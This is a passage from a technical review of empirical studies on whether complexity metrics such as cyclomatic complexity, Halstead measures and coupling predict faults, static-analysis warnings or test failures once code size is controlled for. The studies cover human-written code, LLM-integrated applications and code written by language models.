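In the same year, *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) repeated the analysis on another C++ telecommunications system and got a different result. The system had been running around the world for about seven years, and failures in use had revealed faults in 31 of its 85 classes. The 24 metrics included many detailed measures of coupling, such as the number of times other classes call a class's methods. Some of these hardly varied in this program, which left 16 to test.

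With size held fixed, five metrics had statistically significant links with faults, although the abstract gives the number as four. All five measure coupling. CBO, the general measure from the table above, had an adjusted odds ratio of 5.5, and the others ranged from 2.9 to 5.0. In 16 tests, chance could easily produce one significant result, but it is very unlikely to explain the result for CBO, whose p-value was below 0.0001.

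The figures in the paper imply that size alone had a fit of about 0.08, and adding CBO raised it to 0.30. The best model combined size with CBO and a measure of coupling to parent classes, and it had an AUC of 0.81 on classes left out of the fitting. Size had an odds ratio of only 1.09 in this model and was no longer significant, so in this study size added little once coupling was known.

One likely reason for the difference between the programs is that coupling varied much more in one than in the other. CBO had a standard deviation of 9.2 in the 85-class system, but the odds ratios for the communications framework imply a standard deviation of only about 1.2. If CBO is nearly the same for every class, it can't be used to identify the faulty ones, whatever effect coupling has in general.

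The results for cyclomatic complexity are much less certain in the second program. Summed complexity had a large adjusted odds ratio, 3.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 23, so the data are compatible with both no separate effect and a very large one.

A reanalysis in the original report also gave evidence that structure has a separate effect. El Emam and colleagues took data that Cartwright and Shepperd had collected on 32 C++ classes and added size to the models. Six design metrics were still significantly associated with the number of faults, including the number of attributes (data items) in a class, the number of states it could be in, and how often it read or wrote data. The sample is very small, and several of the six metrics were strongly correlated with each other, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

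### Results from more programs

According to Tahir and colleagues, a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues of six open-source systems found that size significantly affected the link between faults and most object-oriented metrics. Zhou's group recommended routinely controlling for size, as El Emam's had.

The 2014 study also tried to remove the effect of size from the metrics before using them for prediction. A linear regression estimated each metric's expected value for a class of a given size, and the prediction models used only the difference between the actual and expected values. The adjusted metrics generally gave significantly better predictions, both for ranking classes by risk and for classifying them as faulty or sound.

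That is surprising, because size predicts faults and the adjustment removes it. The reason may be how predictions are scored. If the score is the number of faulty classes found per line of code read, a model that favours long classes is at a disadvantage, and removing size can help for that reason alone. Such an improvement would not show that the adjusted metrics contain more information about faults than size does.

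Tahir and colleagues reassessed both groups' conclusions using 23 Java systems with 11,444 classes and 6,603 recorded faults. Five of the systems came from a collection that the 2014 study also used. Simple correlations already showed that complexity indicated faults about as well as size did. In those five systems, the rank correlation with the number of faults ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 for lines of code and from 0.14 to 0.44 for weighted method count, a metric related to summed cyclomatic complexity.

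They had two objections to the earlier statistics. El Emam's comparison of coefficients with and without size never directly estimates the part of the effect that runs through size, and it often misses real effects. The test in the 2014 study assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful with such skewed data. Tahir and colleagues instead drew 5,000 random resamples of the classes in each system and estimated three quantities for each metric:

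- The total effect is the link between the metric and faults when size is ignored.
- The indirect effect is the part of that link that runs through size.
- The direct effect is what remains when size is in the model.

They found that size played a significant role in 13 of the 23 systems when the metric was coupling, and in fewer systems for every other metric. They concluded that the influence of size is inconsistent and that researchers should control for size only in systems where a test finds that influence.

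That conclusion depends on a questionable rule. Tahir and colleagues counted size as significant only if the metric's direct effect was significant too. When adding size made that direct effect disappear, they judged size unlikely to be responsible for the link. But the direct effect should disappear if size explains the whole link, and El Emam and colleagues had reported this pattern as strong confounding.

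In Xerces, a set of Apache tools for reading XML files, weighted method count had a total effect of 0.0744 on the number of faults. Size accounted for 0.0646 of this, or 87%. Tahir and colleagues still recorded no effect of size, because the remaining 0.0099 was not statistically significant.

Their paper gives the estimates in full for Xerces and for Mylyn, a task-management tool for the Eclipse programming environment. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of each link that runs through size:

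| Metric | Mylyn, number of faults | Mylyn, any fault | Xerces, number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted method count | 114% | 102% | 87% |
| Lack of cohesion | 113% | 129% | 89% |
| Response set | 102% | 67% | 65% |
| Coupling | 78% | 52% | 63% |
| Fan-in (classes that refer to this one) | 77% | 59% | 70% |
| Fan-out (classes this one refers to) | 54% | 17% | 62% |

A share above 100% means that, among classes of equal size, higher values of the metric went with slightly fewer faults. Size accounts for more than half of the link between the metric and faults in 17 of the 18 cases. These shares describe the data whether size is a confounder or, as Evanco's objection suggests, a mediator.

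The rule also makes the totals for the 23 systems hard to interpret. Tahir and colleagues recorded size as playing a role in the link between weighted method count and the number of faults in only two systems. In the others, size may have explained none of the link or all of it, or there may have been no clear link to explain. The study shows that programs vary, but it is not good evidence that size is usually unimportant.

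Tahir and colleagues also tested whether the link between a metric and faults changes with size. Complexity varies widely among long Java methods, which suggests that it is most informative in long code. If so, its link with faults should be stronger in large classes. The link was stronger there for weighted method count in Xerces but not in Mylyn. Fewer than five of the 23 systems had a significant interaction of any kind between this metric and size in predicting the number of faults. El Emam and colleagues had found no interactions in the framework they studied. These results are only indirect evidence about long functions, since a large class may consist of many short ones.

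### Single methods and maintenance effort

Cyclomatic complexity correlates less closely with length in single functions than in classes or files, so it may predict more there that length does not. Studies of single functions have often tried to predict maintenance effort, measured by how often people change the code. *Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) examined whether metrics indicate maintenance effort for single methods, because earlier studies had contradicted one another.

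Results for changes need not match results for faults, because a correct method may still change every month as tax rules or customers' wishes change. Size matters for both outcomes, though, and Zhou and colleagues found this for changes in Eclipse.

*An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) measured changes and bugs in about 785,000 methods from 49 open-source projects. Longer methods required more maintenance, and large methods that developers had broken up required less. The study recommends keeping methods within 24 lines and reports that methods within this limit were also more readable and easier to test. It calls this controlling for size, by which it means limiting the length of methods rather than comparing methods of equal length.

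The finding fits the view that much of what complexity metrics measure comes with length. A team that limits length will also get lower complexity scores. But a reviewer cannot use the finding to judge whether the more complex of two 60-line methods is more likely to be wrong. Another weakness of the comparison with broken-up methods is that developers choose which methods to break up and may choose those that are easy to divide.

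### Applications built around language models

The most recent of these studies, *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is about programs that call a language model while they run, for example to plan a task or choose a tool. Part of their logic is in prompts, the instructions to the model in ordinary English. The study covers these programs whoever wrote them, so it does not answer the question about code that language models write.

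Xu and colleagues measured 118 components from 18 open-source projects. A component is typically a class that connects a prompt to the functions a model may call, and the median length was 200 lines. They computed 52 metrics, 11 of them traditional, and obtained three outcomes from each component's history:

- the number of parts that developers had fixed at least twice
- the number of months in which the component changed
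- the number of people who changed it

The researchers adjusted every rank correlation for the logarithm of lines of code and kept only metrics whose adjusted correlations were significant for all three outcomes. Ten of the 52 metrics met this criterion. Three of them were traditional metrics: response set, Halstead length and Halstead volume. Cyclomatic complexity, which had a correlation of 0.87 with lines of code, did not meet it.

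| Metric | Average correlation, unadjusted | Average correlation, size-adjusted | Correlation with repeated fixes, size-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Halstead difficulty | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Halstead effort | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Halstead volume | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Response set | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attributes used | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
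| Memory attributes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The averages cover all three outcomes, but the metrics did considerably better on repeated fixes, the outcome closest to faults. With 118 components, an adjusted correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be significant. Cyclomatic complexity just reached this for repeated fixes, while its adjusted correlations with months and people were very close to zero. Halstead's difficulty and effort both had adjusted correlations above 0.3 with repeated fixes, but failed the overall test because of the other outcomes. A reader interested in faults would conclude from the last column that Halstead's metrics contain information that lines of code do not.

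That column warrants caution because half of the components had no repeated fixes, and because Xu and colleagues identified fixes from developers' descriptions of their changes. Part of the advantage of Halstead's metrics may also come from measuring size more finely than lines of code do.

Xu and colleagues explain the ten surviving metrics mainly by what they call structural breadth, the number of distinct things a component has to manage. Two components of 200 lines might store 3 or 30 separate pieces of memory, such as a conversation history or a cache, and might call a language model in one place or in eight. Length does not determine these counts, so they can add information that length does not provide. The number of places that call a model had an average correlation of 0.38 with the outcomes both before and after adjusting for size. Response set also fits this explanation because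 it counts distinct methods. Halstead's length and volume do not fit it, and Xu and colleagues treat them as a weak leftover effect of size.

They found a similar contrast between prompts and code. The share of a prompt's instructions that contain a condition, such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask", had an average adjusted correlation of 0.27. The closest equivalent for code, branches per line, averaged 0.06. In these programs, some of the decisions that make a component hard to maintain are apparently in the prompts, which McCabe's metric doesn't cover.

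The study's results do not fit the idea of structural breadth neatly, though the idea is plausible. The number of methods, the number of tools and the number of other classes a component depends on also count distinct things, but their average adjusted correlations were all between 0.01 and 0.06. The average was 0.33 for the number of attributes used while the component runs and −0.20 for the number set up when the component is created. Someone who knew only the principle could not have predicted which counts would still correlate with faults after the adjustment.

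Xu and colleagues also tried the metrics on 20 components from six other projects. The adjusted correlations were 0.44 for attributes used and 0.40 for memory attributes, close to their averages in the main sample. The correlation for response set fell to 0.08, and those for cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's metrics became negative. With only 20 components, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, and none of the positive ones did. The number of calls to a model, one of the best predictors in the main sample, was not among the metrics that stayed positive. Xu and colleagues attribute this to newer programming frameworks, which hide such calls from a tool that looks for them in the code.

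### How much of the link size explains

It is fair to say that size explains most of the link between a class's summed cyclomatic complexity and its faults. In El Emam's framework, holding size fixed removed all of the positive link. For weighted method count, a closely related metric, size accounted for between 87% and slightly more than 100% of the link in the two Java systems with full estimates. The 85-class system is too small to be evidence either way.

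Controlling for size removed 93% of the link between coupling and faults in the framework, measured in log odds, but only 52% to 78% in the Java systems. In the 85-class system, coupling predicted faults much better than size did. These results don't justify saying that size generally accounts for most of the link.

How much of a metric's correlation is explained by size also depends on the outcome studied. Xu and colleagues averaged three maintenance outcomes and found that adjusting for size removed about 85% of the correlation for cyclomatic complexity, half for Halstead volume and 39% for response set. For repeated fixes alone, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's metrics kept more of their correlation than they did on average. These percentages and the figures for faults come from different statistical scales, so they are only roughly comparable.

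These studies offer the least evidence about single functions. None of them compares the faults in functions of equal length but different complexity, which is the comparison a reviewer would need. Results for classes are a poor substitute because complexity is less closely correlated with length in single functions, so size may explain less of the link between complexity and faults there.

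## Complexity and static-analysis warnings in human and AI-written functions

Improta and colleagues studied single functions written by humans and by AI and adjusted for length, but they measured static-analysis warnings rather than faults. Most of the link between complexity and warnings disappeared after this adjustment, both in human code and in ChatGPT's.

### The functions and the analysers

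The human functions came from about 34,000 open-source projects on GitHub. Two open models, DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion), each wrote new versions in Python, Java and C. The third set came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (labelled "ChatGPT" in the study) for Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. In a comparison on 2,000 tasks, the two OpenAI models wrote noticeably different code, so their results are not interchangeable.

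| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 285,249 | 221,795 | 280,518 |
| Analyser | Pylint | PMD | Clang-Tidy |
| Rules kept | 350 | 226 | 258 |
| Mean lines, human | 12.8 | 14.1 | 26.4 |
| Mean lines, AI models | 6.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity, human | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity, AI models | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

They also ran Semgrep, which looks for security weaknesses, on all the code. To compare languages, they sorted the rules of the other three analysers into six classes from Orthogonal Defect Classification, an established scheme that groups problems by the kind of change that would fix them. For example, the Assignment class covers variables that are set wrongly or never used, and the Interface class covers how a function exchanges data with other code.

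The AI-written functions were about half as long as the human ones, but they did not always have fewer warnings. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder's functions averaged 7.2 lines and had 574,916 warnings in total, compared with 429,247 for the human functions. ChatGPT's averaged 6.8 lines and had 185,110 warnings. Length is therefore a poor guide to which author's code has more warnings. The study's correlations don't compare authors, because Improta and colleagues calculated them separately for each author in each language.

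### Correlations before and after adjusting for length

Improta and colleagues calculated Spearman (rank) correlations and then adjusted them for lines of code. These are the results for the total number of PMD warnings on human-written Java:

| Metric | Unadjusted | Size-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.55 | |
| Cyclomatic complexity | about +0.49 | +0.13 |
| Nesting depth | about +0.49 | +0.15 |
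| Halstead volume | about +0.49 | +0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Length alone correlated more strongly with warnings than any of the complexity metrics did. Solving the partial correlation formula for each metric's correlation with length gives implied values of about 0.76 for cyclomatic complexity, 0.85 for Halstead volume and −0.92 for the Maintainability Index. The index follows length so closely that it adds almost nothing beyond it.

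With more than 200,000 functions, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant, so the +0.13 for cyclomatic complexity is not due to chance. But cyclomatic complexity is of little use to a reviewer who already knows a function's length, because the best weighted combination of the two would have a correlation of about 0.56 with warnings, compared with 0.55 for length alone.

The correlations fell similarly for ChatGPT's Java and for human code in Python and C. They were generally small for the other models too, but DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had more exceptions. Improta and colleagues concluded that the unadjusted correlations were mostly due to size.

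This analysis was new in the 2026 study. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had already compared the warnings and complexity of the Python and Java functions, but it did not test whether complexity predicted warnings. It found that AI-written code was simpler yet had more security warnings. That finding compares averages between human and AI authors, so complexity could still predict warnings within each author's code.

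No metric had a size-adjusted correlation with security warnings above 0.21 in either direction, for any author or language. The same was true when Improta and colleagues counted only severe warnings. They concluded that complexity explains security warnings even less well than it explains other warnings.

The small correlations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because security warnings are rare. Only 3% of the human Java functions had one, so nearly all the functions tie at zero. Even a metric that ranked every function with a security warning above every function without one would have an unadjusted rank correlation of only about 0.30 with security warnings. An unadjusted correlation of 0.10 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.67, which could be useful for choosing which functions to read. The study does not report AUCs, so we don't know how well any of the metrics,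 including length, would rank functions by security risk.

### Warnings that depend on the metrics

PMD's two rules against complexity probably account for part of the remaining correlation in human-written Java. CyclomaticComplexity produced the most warnings, 15,435, and CognitiveComplexity, whose score gives extra weight to nesting, produced 13,065.

These rules link complexity to warnings even among methods of equal length. If one 60-line method has a complexity of 4 and another has 25, only the second is likely to get the warning, whether or not either contains a mistake. Improta and colleagues kept both rules in their counts. Without them, the size-adjusted correlations of +0.13 for cyclomatic complexity and +0.15 for nesting would probably be even closer to zero.

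This problem is probably smaller for the AI-written Java, which was much less complex on average. Neither rule was among the five most frequent for any of the three models.

A similar problem affects the largest size-adjusted correlations in C, which link the number of parameters a function takes to warnings in the Interface class. The correlation was +0.56 for human code, +0.54 for gpt-oss, +0.49 for Qwen2.5-Coder and +0.30 for DeepSeek-Coder. Most of these warnings came from one Clang-Tidy rule about parameters that a caller could easily swap by accident. For instance, C's standard function for copying memory takes a destination pointer followed by a source pointer, and the compiler may not report an error if a programmer swaps them.

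A function with one parameter cannot trigger this rule, and each extra parameter gives it another chance to apply. The rule produced 96% of the Interface warnings on human C code but only 56% of those on DeepSeek-Coder's, which may be why DeepSeek-Coder's correlation was the lowest. Improta and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that functions with more parameters are generally worse. The rule identifies a real risk, but the mistake would be in the code that calls the function.

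Parameter count also correlated with Assignment warnings in Python after adjustment for size (+0.33 for DeepSeek-Coder and +0.26 for Qwen2.5-Coder). This is probably because these models tend to leave arguments unused, and a function with more arguments can have more unused ones.

### DeepSeek-Coder's unnecessary classes

For one type of warning, DeepSeek-Coder's simpler code had more warnings than its complex code of the same length. The warnings belong to a class called Function/Class/Object, which covers the way code is organised into functions and classes. The size-adjusted correlations were:

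| Metric | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.29 | −0.26 |
| Nesting depth | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Halstead volume | −0.45 | −0.42 |
| Maintainability Index | +0.49 | +0.42 |

Improta and colleagues attribute this to scaffolding, meaning classes and other structure that the task does not need. For example, a model asked for a function that converts temperatures might write a class with an empty constructor and one short method. The code has almost no decisions, but Pylint warns that the class has too few public methods. DeepSeek-Coder's Python had 64,279 such warnings. Its most frequent warning in Java, with 41,669 cases, was about fields that the code never changes and could have declared as constant. The pattern did not appear in C, which has no classes.

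The way the study measured length may have strengthened these correlations. The complexity metrics describe individual functions, but the study adjusted for the length of everything the model wrote, including class declarations and fields. These can trigger warnings, but they don't make any function more complex. Among outputs of equal length, those with more declarations and fields would therefore tend to have lower complexity scores and more warnings.

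This exception is still a good reason not to treat low complexity as a sign of clean code. But it isn't evidence that simple code is more often incorrect, because it comes from one model's tendency to write unnecessary classes, and code with an unnecessary class can still work.

### Naturalness

Improta and colleagues also tested naturalness, or predictability, which is not based on counts of decisions or symbols. They split the code into tokens, such as names, numbers and punctuation marks, and trained a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of each token from the five before it. Naturalness is measured by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

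H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | the five tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 contributes 5 bits. Higher cross-entropy means the code is less predictable, or less natural. Human Python averaged 5.06 bits per token, about as uncertain as a choice among 33 equally likely tokens.

Much of that uncertainty comes from names. ChatGPT's Python had a higher cross-entropy than the human code, at 5.26 bits, because it used more varied names. Improta and colleagues also measured the code after replacing every name and literal value with a placeholder for its role, such as "variable" or "function". With nine tokens of context, human Python averaged about 0.95 bits, ChatGPT's and Qwen2.5-Coder's 0.82, and DeepSeek-Coder's 0.75. With placeholders, human code was the least predictable in all three languages.

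They used this second version, with five tokens of context, to test the link with warnings. Each author's code got its scores from a model trained on other code by the same author, so a high score means that a function is unusual for that author. A positive correlation means that less predictable code has more warnings. After adjusting for length, the correlations with the total number of warnings were:

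| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI models | weakly positive | weakly positive | weakly positive |
| DeepSeek-Coder | −0.18 | −0.07 | near zero or weakly positive |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.14 | near zero | near zero or weakly positive |

The idea that unnatural code might be wrong comes from research on human programmers. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that less predictable code was more likely to be part of a later bug fix. Cross-entropy was about as effective for choosing code to inspect as the static analysers PMD and FindBugs, given the same amount of inspection. Using cross-entropy to decide which of the analysers' warnings to check first worked best. The small positive correlations for human code are in the direction this work suggests, although they concern warnings rather than bug fixes.

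The correlations are negative for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder in Python because their most predictable code was often boilerplate that repeatedly triggered the same warnings. DeepSeek-Coder's negative correlation was concentrated in warnings about class organisation (−0.24), and Qwen2.5-Coder's in Assignment warnings (−0.18), many of them about unused arguments. A reviewer who started with the least natural functions would find slightly more warnings than average in human Python and fewer in these two models' Python. Reviewers would have to test the direction of the correlation for each new model before using naturalness to choose what to read, and even the strongest of these correlations with total warnings is weak.

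### Warnings and incorrect behaviour

Improta and colleagues did not run the functions, and they say their results are not evidence about correctness. They had no tests for the nearly 800,000 functions, which had been taken out of their original projects. They counted an output as "incorrect" only if it was empty or not valid code. Of DeepSeek-Coder's 20,783 incorrect Python outputs, 19,612 were empty. An empty output does not do what the programmer asked, but it contains nothing for an analyser to warn about.

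They checked a random sample of warnings and found that the code matched the patterns described by the rules. This shows that the tools worked as designed, but not how often the warnings pointed to real mistakes.

Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms matter little for their comparisons because each tool applied the same rules to every author's code. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between authors, but not of the correlations with complexity. If a tool gives more false alarms on complex functions, complexity will correlate with warnings even if those functions contain no more mistakes than simple ones. If the tool misses more mistakes in complex functions, the correlation will be too low.

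Analysers also disagree with one another. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites one case in which the analysers Bandit and CodeQL checked the same set of generated programs. Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of them and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. In another case, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java. A correlation between complexity and security warnings could therefore change substantially if researchers used another tool.

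Programs that pass their tests can have many warnings. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. The Qwen3-235B programs that passed all their tests on hard problems averaged 13.9 Pylint warnings each. Most of these warnings were about coding conventions, including many types that Improta and colleagues had excluded, but about 2.6 per program were about other issues.

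### Older and newer models

The AI models in the main study were already old when it was published. ChatGPT's Python and Java code dated from April 2023, and its short, simple functions may not be typical of what newer models write. If newer models write longer functions with more varied structure, complexity could vary more among functions of equal length.

Huang and colleagues included newer models, and their results are consistent with length playing a large role in the number of warnings. From easy to hard problems, the average length of Qwen3-235B's passing programs rose from 11.4 to 41.1 lines, and Pylint warnings per program rose from 5.2 to 13.9. Warnings per 100 lines fell from 45.7 to 33.8, though some of that fall may simply come from dividing by lines. Cyclomatic complexity also rose, from 4.6 to 14.5, so these averages can't show whether complexity matters among programs of equal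 length.

Improta and colleagues separately tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They chose 600 tasks, 200 in each language, on which the older models' code had tended to trigger warnings. Claude's functions were much closer in length to the human ones, at 99% of the human average in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C.

| | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a warning | 62.0% | 63.0% |
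| Java functions with a warning | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| C functions with a warning | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Total warnings, all languages | 947 | 933 |
| Functions with a security warning, all languages | 22.7% | 30.2% |

The first four rows exclude security warnings. Claude's warnings were also similar in type to those on human code, without DeepSeek-Coder's excess of warnings about classes. This suggests the negative correlations from scaffolding were specific to one model and may not apply to newer ones. Security warnings differed most clearly in Python, where 28.0% of Claude's functions had one, compared with 15.5% of the human functions.

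The percentages do not describe Claude's code in general, because Improta and colleagues selected tasks on which at least two of the older models had three or more warnings each. They also did not calculate correlations between complexity and warnings for Claude or test whether its functions worked. A sample of 200 functions per language would have been too small to reliably detect a correlation as weak as the +0.13 that remained for cyclomatic complexity in human Java, because the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.14 at that sample size.

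## Complexity and failed tests in AI-written code

A failed test is more direct evidence of incorrect code than an analyser finding. The most detailed study of complexity and test failures in AI-written code covered eleven combinations of model and benchmark. Complexity metrics predicted failures clearly better than a constant guess in only two of them. The researchers did not check whether the metrics predicted failures better than code length alone.

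### Fifty-three metrics and one wrong answer

*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) used logistic regression to predict whether Python functions written by language models for benchmark tasks would pass their tests. The predictions were based on 53 metrics computed for each function, including cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's metrics, the Maintainability Index, nesting depth, the number of lines, and counts of loops, variables, numbers and each Python keyword. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

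Sepidband and colleagues introduce their idea with a HumanEval task, which is to return the even digits between two positive integers. GPT-4o's function returned every even number in the range, so for 5 and 20 it would give 6, 8, 10 and so on up to 20, when the right answer is 6 and 8. This incorrect function has a Halstead effort of 94.89, compared with 48.60 for a correct answer that GPT-4o wrote later and 42.79 for the benchmark's own solution. They take this difference as a sign that some complexity metrics can predict correctness.

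GPT-4o's wrong answer is shorter than its correct one, with 5 lines against 8 if each statement has its own line. The wrong answer has the higher effort because of how the measuring tool, Radon, counts. The published scores match a count that includes only arithmetic and comparison operators and their operands. The wrong function tests `i % 2 == 0`, which has two operators. The correct one tests `i in {2, 4, 6, 8}`, which has one, and the whole set counts as a single operand. The count excludes the extra lines in the correct answer, which create a list and add to it.

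Adding `and i < 10` to the condition in GPT-4o's function also corrects it. By the same count, this raises the effort from 94.89 to about 259. So even within this one task, a correct answer can have higher or lower effort than the wrong one.

### Accuracy and the majority baseline

Sepidband and colleagues measured how often the regression predicted the outcome correctly on answers left out of the fitting. They tried it with all 53 metrics and with four methods of selecting the most useful ones. The best accuracies look high in places, but they need comparing with the majority baseline, which the paper does not report. The pass rates in its later experiments supply an approximate one:

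| Benchmark (tasks) | Model | Majority baseline | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164) | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.921 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.683 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.714 |
| MBPP (257) | GPT-4o | 0.68–0.70 | 0.740 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.662 |
| LeetCode (561) | GPT-4o | 0.91–0.92 | 0.897 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.814 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.693 |
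| BigCodeBench-Hard (148) | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.722 |
| | o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.595 |

MBPP has short, basic problems, and BigCodeBench-Hard has practical tasks that need many library functions. Most answers failed on BigCodeBench-Hard, so the baseline there comes from always predicting failure. Ranges appear where the paper gives two pass rates for the same model and benchmark.

Most of the variation in accuracy comes from the baseline, and the correlation between the two is about 0.9 across the eleven rows. For GPT-4o on LeetCode, always predicting a pass would have been slightly more accurate than using the metrics, though Sepidband and colleagues regard those results as evidence that the metrics are robust there. They call the results on MBPP weak, but Llama 3.1 on MBPP is one of the two cases in which the metrics helped most.

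The other is GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, where the accuracy of 0.683 is 12 percentage points above the baseline, or about 20 more correct predictions out of 164. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the improvement is probably real. It may be smaller than 12 points, though, because 0.683 is the best of several attempts. With all 53 metrics, the accuracy was 0.566, almost exactly the baseline.

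Llama's result on MBPP depends less on how the researchers selected the metrics, since accuracy ranged only from 0.622 to 0.662 and was 0.635 with all 53 metrics. The baseline is uncertain, however, because the pass rate of 0.55 comes from MBPP's 257 test tasks, and the regression may also have used answers to its 120 training tasks.

The remaining improvements are too small to separate from chance. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the difference between 0.921 and 0.89 is about five of the 164 tasks. GPT-4o failed only about 18 tasks, so each regression was fitted to roughly 14 failures, with as many as 53 candidate metrics. With so few failures and so many metrics, a regression easily fits accidental patterns. This probably also explains why using all 53 metrics for o3-mini gave an accuracy of 0.432, far worse than always predicting failure.

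Even with accuracy at or below the baseline, the metrics could rank failed answers above most correct ones. Sepidband and colleagues do not report AUC, which would have measured this.

### Which metrics mattered, and in which direction

Sepidband and colleagues ranked the metrics by their Shapley values, which estimate each metric's average contribution to a prediction. For GPT-4o on one part of HumanEval, the highest-ranked metrics were Halstead length, vocabulary and effort, the number of lines, and the number of arithmetic operations. All five tend to grow as a function gets longer, although Radon's Halstead counts leave out much of the code.

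The ranking can't show which of these metrics matters. When several metrics carry nearly the same information, a regression can distribute weight among them in many ways with almost no effect on its predictions. Some of the 53 metrics carry exactly the same information. Halstead's programming time, for example, is his effort metric divided by 18. Comparing the full regression with one fitted on the number of lines alone would show how much the other 52 metrics add. Sepidband and colleagues don't report a lines-only model, so even the two clear successes could be due to code length.

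Sepidband and colleagues also compared the median value of each metric for passing and failing answers. GPT-4o's and Llama's failed answers tended to be longer and more complex than their correct ones. GPT-3.5's failed answers tended to be simpler, which they suggest is because the model left out details the task required. A reviewer who read the most complex functions first would therefore probably find GPT-4o's mistakes early and GPT-3.5's late. Results for newer models also do not settle whether failed code tends to be longer or shorter. Huang and colleagues found that programs that passed their tests on LiveCodeBench tended to be longer than those that failed.

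On HumanEval, failed answers from all three models tended to have deeper nesting and more comparisons. Structure might have an effect that length doesn't explain, since GPT-3.5's failures were otherwise simpler. But this analysis does not hold length fixed, and the failed and correct answers are for different tasks.

### Asking a model to change its metrics

Sepidband and colleagues then used the metrics to repair failed answers. GPT-4o wrote extra tests for each task. When an answer failed them, the researchers told the model that its code was incorrect and asked for a new version with "different values" for the five metrics that had ranked highest on that benchmark. They repeated this up to five times and checked the final answers with the benchmark's own tests. For comparison, they had each model simply write failed answers again.

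| Benchmark | Model | First attempt | After plain regeneration | After metric feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| LeetCode | GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
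| | o3-mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The feedback beat plain regeneration at least slightly in every row. For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the difference is 13 points, or about 21 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that gain came in the first round, when the pass rate rose from 0.56 to 0.72. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the feedback also added about 3 points when Sepidband and colleagues used it after Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures before trying again.

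These gains don't show that the wrong level of complexity caused the failures, because the prompt asked for different complexity values without saying whether they should be higher or lower. A simpler explanation is that the request made the model write something new. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, where a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time. Plain regeneration would then often repeat the mistake, and almost any instruction to change the code would give the model a better chance of avoiding it.

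Sepidband and colleagues suggest that the request usually makes code more complex, which would explain why GPT-3.5, whose failed answers were too simple, gained most. If so, the repaired answers should have higher metric values than the failed ones, and the answers whose values rose most should be the most likely to pass. The paper reports neither comparison.

A placebo prompt would separate the explanations. It would keep the same wording and number of items but ask GPT-3.5 to change properties that cannot affect correctness, such as the average length of variable names, the number of blank lines or the number of comments. If GPT-3.5 still reached about 0.76 on HumanEval, the metrics would have helped only by prompting the model to change its code. If it stayed near 0.63, the content of the request would matter.

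A further prompt could name five random complexity metrics from the 53, to test whether the ranking was useful. Others could specify higher or lower values. Even a clear improvement over the placebo would leave the cause uncertain. For example, a request for a different number of comparisons may lead a model to recheck its conditions. In the even-digits task, the mistake was in a condition and was unrelated to the number of comparisons.

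### Code that a model reads

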